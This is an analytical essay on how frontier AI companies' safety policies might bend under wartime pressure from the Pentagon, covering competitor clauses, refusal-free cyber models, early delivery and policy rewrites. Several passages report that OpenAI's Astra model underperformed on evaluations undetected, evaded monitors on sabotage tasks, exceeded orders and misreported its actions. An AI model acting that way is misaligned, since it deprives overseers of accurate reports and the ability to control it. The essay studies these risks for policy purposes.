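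Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has little bearing on the request because none of its four thresholds concerns hacking. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers automated research, and one covers misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. Anthropic expects that the last might eventually apply to AI systems deployed within government. For now, Anthropic's decision would depend mainly on its usage terms and on whether it was willing to train Claude to refuse less. The policy would apply if the Pentagon also wanted Claude without its biological classifiers, but it already allows exemptions for trusted users.

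Google reportedly agreed to help adjust its filters at the government's request. Google's framework would still require adequate safeguards if the model had crossed a misuse threshold, but the company could argue that a closed military network was enough protection.

The public might learn very little about any of this. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning, with redactions, for "major deployments", but does not define the term. Anthropic must report noteworthy changes to the safeguards it has described, usually in its next Risk Report, which could be up to six months away. It also promises to try to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing risk, but that promise does not cover temporary changes, and Anthropic could call a wartime exception temporary.

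### A model in service before its tests are finished

OpenAI's framework has no wartime waiver. Before releasing any frontier model outside the company, OpenAI must put it through automated tests, and a model at the High threshold must also have adequate safeguards. But OpenAI could shorten much of the rest of the process, because its experts carry out deeper investigations only when the Safety Advisory Group asks for them, and it uses outside testers only when they are "available and feasible".

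OpenAI also has a fast track that lets the group review a report urgently if "a risk of severe harm rapidly develops". A war that could kill thousands of people arguably fits that wording, though OpenAI's example is a change in its understanding of a model's safety, and it probably did not have in mind a customer who needs a model quickly. The fast track speeds up the group's review but doesn't waive the tests. The chief executive can also decide without the group.

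Three weeks is not unusually long for such tests. OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspecting that Astra had Critical cyber capability to concluding that it did.

A company can sometimes release a model before it has finished measuring what the model can do if it assumes the worst and applies the stricter safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It is harder to release a model before finishing tests of the safeguards themselves. If nobody has checked whether a monitor catches a model that exceeds its orders, the only cautious assumption is that it doesn't, and the company would have to find some other protection.

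Rushed tests are also more likely to mislead. OpenAI reported that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected and could sometimes get past the monitors on sabotage tasks. The conditions were artificial, and Astra followed safety restrictions better than its predecessor overall. But a team with three days left would have little chance of finding such behaviour.

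The Pentagon might get a model that exceeds its orders and misreports what it has done. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to do both. Tests led OpenAI to cancel it, but the Pentagon would already have had the model if it had taken delivery before those tests.

In September 2026 OpenAI argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run, which would tighten its own requirements. It had not yet adopted this as a formal framework, so the proposal would not have stopped an early delivery.

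Anthropic's policy requires less before a release, and its Risk Reports can come after a model's deployment. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it "publicly" deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A model that only the Pentagon can use is not publicly deployed, and it isn't internally deployed either, because the Pentagon is not part of Anthropic. Read literally, the policy's reporting duties might therefore not cover the model at all. Anthropic may not have intended this gap, and it could voluntarily include the model in a report as far as secrecy allowed. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments, but the policy names no test that the company must finish first.

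Google's policy allows it to skip its assessment of dangerous capabilities for low-risk releases to a few trusted testers. Releasing a powerful hacking model for use in a war is not low risk, so Google could not honestly rely on this exception, though it might try to describe the first weeks of military use as a trial.

If a company refused to deliver a model early, the president might try to compel it under the Defense Production Act, provided Congress had kept the Act in force. An order to hand over an unreleased model would raise many of the same legal doubts as an order to retrain a model.

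### Rewriting the policy

A company that couldn't meet one of these conditions could change it. At OpenAI, the chief executive would decide, as with an adjustment under the competitor clause. The need for secrecy makes rewriting the framework more attractive than using the clause, because acknowledging an adjustment would reveal that OpenAI had found a careless rival, whereas a new version of the framework could cite the war in general terms without revealing intelligence.

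OpenAI's framework sets no deadline for publishing a revision. California's 30-day deadline most clearly applies to the separate Governance Framework, which OpenAI has designated for compliance with that state's law. Careful revisions take OpenAI longer than 30 days. The rewrite it announced in August 2026 had apparently not appeared by late November. But OpenAI could write a sentence exempting national-defence work in an afternoon.

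Anthropic could not keep such an exemption secret without breaking its own rules, because it must publish each new version of the policy by the day it takes effect. The policy provides for redacting Risk Reports but not the policy itself. However, Anthropic can revise the policy quickly. New versions took effect on 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. In a war, the board might have only days to choose between keeping a promise and granting the government's request.

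GovAI was concerned that other developers would treat Anthropic's February rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures. A wartime exemption at one company would give its rivals a better excuse. GovAI also thought it was better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow. By that reasoning, a published exemption that expired when the war ended would do less damage than quietly ignoring the policy.

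The table collects the answers for all four events.

| Event | Company | What the policy permits | Who decides | What the company must publish | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Chinese model without safeguards | OpenAI | Weaker cyber safeguards, if it meets every condition of the competitor clause | Chief executive; the board can reverse the decision | An acknowledgement, and information showing that it is still more protective | Overall risk must not rise meaningfully, and secrecy may prevent the acknowledgement |
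| | Anthropic | Carrying on without delay, but not weakening its planned protections | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust if the comparison plays a major role | A comparison with competitors if its case relies on them, with redactions | Its plan to maintain chemical and biological protections |
| | Google | Nothing new, because it compares only public models | An unnamed "governance function" | Nothing | Its safeguards must be adequate without the comparison |
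| Cyber model without refusals | OpenAI | Supplying it to a vetted customer | Chief executive; the board can reverse the decision | Its reasoning, if the deployment is "major", with redactions | Safeguards against the model's own misconduct, and security for the weights |
| | Anthropic | Mostly outside the policy, which has no cyber threshold | The company, after the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews any major contract | Noteworthy changes to safeguards, usually in the next Risk Report | Its two usage limits, and refusals trained into Claude |
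| | Google | Probably supplying it on a closed network | The "governance function"; the government can request filter changes | Nothing specific | Adequate safeguards, if the model has crossed a misuse threshold |
| Delivery before tests finish | OpenAI | A shorter review | Chief executive, with or without the Safety Advisory Group | Test results, if the deployment is "major", with redactions | Automated tests, and adequate safeguards for a High or Critical model |
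| | Anthropic | Early delivery, with its planned protections | Responsible Scaling Officer and company leadership | Possibly nothing, if only the military uses the model | Its plan to maintain chemical and biological protections |
| | Google | Skipping the assessment only for low-risk releases to a few trusted testers | The "governance function" | Nothing specific | The assessment, in every other case |
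| Rewritten policy | OpenAI | Any change | Chief executive; the board can reverse the decision | The new text, with no deadline in the framework | Nothing in the framework |
| | Anthropic | Any change | Board, after consulting the Trust | The new text by the day it takes effect, with a log of changes | Nothing in the policy |
| | Google | Any change | Not publicly specified | The change and its reasons within 30 days, under California law | Nothing in the framework |

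### Why a company might hold its line

A company might well do less than its policy permits. Its staff might object, it might fear lawsuits or lost customers, and the military might want some of the safeguards.

Employee pressure helped end Google's part in Project Maven in 2018 but had no visible effect on the company's 2026 Pentagon agreement, which Google reached about two months after the war with Iran began. In a war over Taiwan, some employees would object more strongly, while others would want to help.

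Anthropic makes it easier to object than most companies do. Its staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, the board receives quarterly updates on those reports, and Anthropic promises that no non-disparagement agreement will stop people from raising safety concerns in public. But these protections are of little help once the board has rewritten the policy, and they don't entitle anyone to reveal classified information.

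Fear of lawsuits would do more to preserve safeguards on the models the public uses than on those the military uses. The Defense Production Act shields a company from damages for obeying an order, but it would not cover a voluntary decision to loosen ChatGPT's safeguards because of a Chinese model. If a criminal then used ChatGPT in an attack, the victims' lawyers could quote OpenAI's public acknowledgement that it had lowered its safeguards. The evidence for this deterrent is mostly a legal argument by Williams and colleagues, not a record of companies losing such cases.

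There is better evidence that customers can reward a refusal. The D.C. Circuit, which sided with the Pentagon, cited signs in its April order that Anthropic had gained financially from rejecting the "all lawful uses" term. One was an article in the trade publication Digiday suggesting that giving up $200 million might prove "the best marketing spend in Silicon Valley for years". The court also accepted that Anthropic had documented potentially significant losses. The case may be a poor guide to a war over Taiwan, because Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Customers who admired that might be much less impressed by a company that withheld a hacking model during a war in which American ships were being sunk.

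The military's need for reliable systems would probably hold up better in a war than any of these policies. A commander doesn't want a model that attacks the wrong network and lies about it. The Pentagon also can't count on a closed network to contain such a model. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

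This need gives the Pentagon good reason to want alignment tests, but much less reason to want refusals, which it already regards as a form of unreliability. Monitoring is somewhere in between. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity in its own research environments if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. An officer who welcomed such a rule during an exercise might still strongly object to it in battle.

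A war would therefore most likely relax safeguards for the military long before it relaxed them for the public. By granting trusted access, a company could give the Pentagon most of what it wanted without citing a rival or rewriting its policy, and perhaps without announcing anything. The war with Iran fits this pattern only loosely. Anthropic did not cite the war in its recorded reasons for its four policy revisions between April and July 2026, and OpenAI has given no sign of using its competitor clause. But that war did not test the clause, because Iran has no frontier developer that could have triggered it.

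### The November 2026 statements on human control

On 20 November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He called the agreement one of the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*) and said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). China's account was more general, calling for AI to be kept "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

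The agreement would not affect any of the four events in the scenario. It does not limit what a model may refuse, how much testing it needs or how a company amends its policy. A hacking model without refusals would comply with the agreement as long as officers directed it.

It is more relevant to autonomous weapons, but its terms are vague. If a model picks 300 Chinese ships and missile launchers overnight and an officer approves the list in ten minutes, a person has taken part in the decision, but has spent an average of two seconds on each target. If a single drone loses its data link and chooses its own target, no person is involved, but the strike may not be a "major" action. It is also unclear whether a model that moves through an enemy's computer network on its own is taking a major military action.

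The statements have no legal force on their own. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how it would work. OpenAI's contract bars the independent direction of autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so a spoken understanding between two presidents does not by itself trigger that limit. If the Pentagon wrote the understanding into its directive on autonomous weapons, OpenAI's limit would become stronger without any change to the contract.

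Neither government could easily check whether the other was keeping its word, because software that waits for an officer's approval looks much the same from outside as software that doesn't. If American intelligence reported that China had removed people from its decisions, Washington would have to decide, on secret evidence, whether this justified lowering its own standard. OpenAI would face much the same problem under its competitor clause, but Washington, unlike OpenAI, would have no duty to announce the change.

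The statements could still help a company that wanted to refuse. When Anthropic would not drop its limit on lethal autonomous warfare, the Pentagon accused it of claiming a veto over military operations. Anthropic could now reply that, at least for major military actions, its limit matches what the treasury secretary says the president agreed to with Xi.
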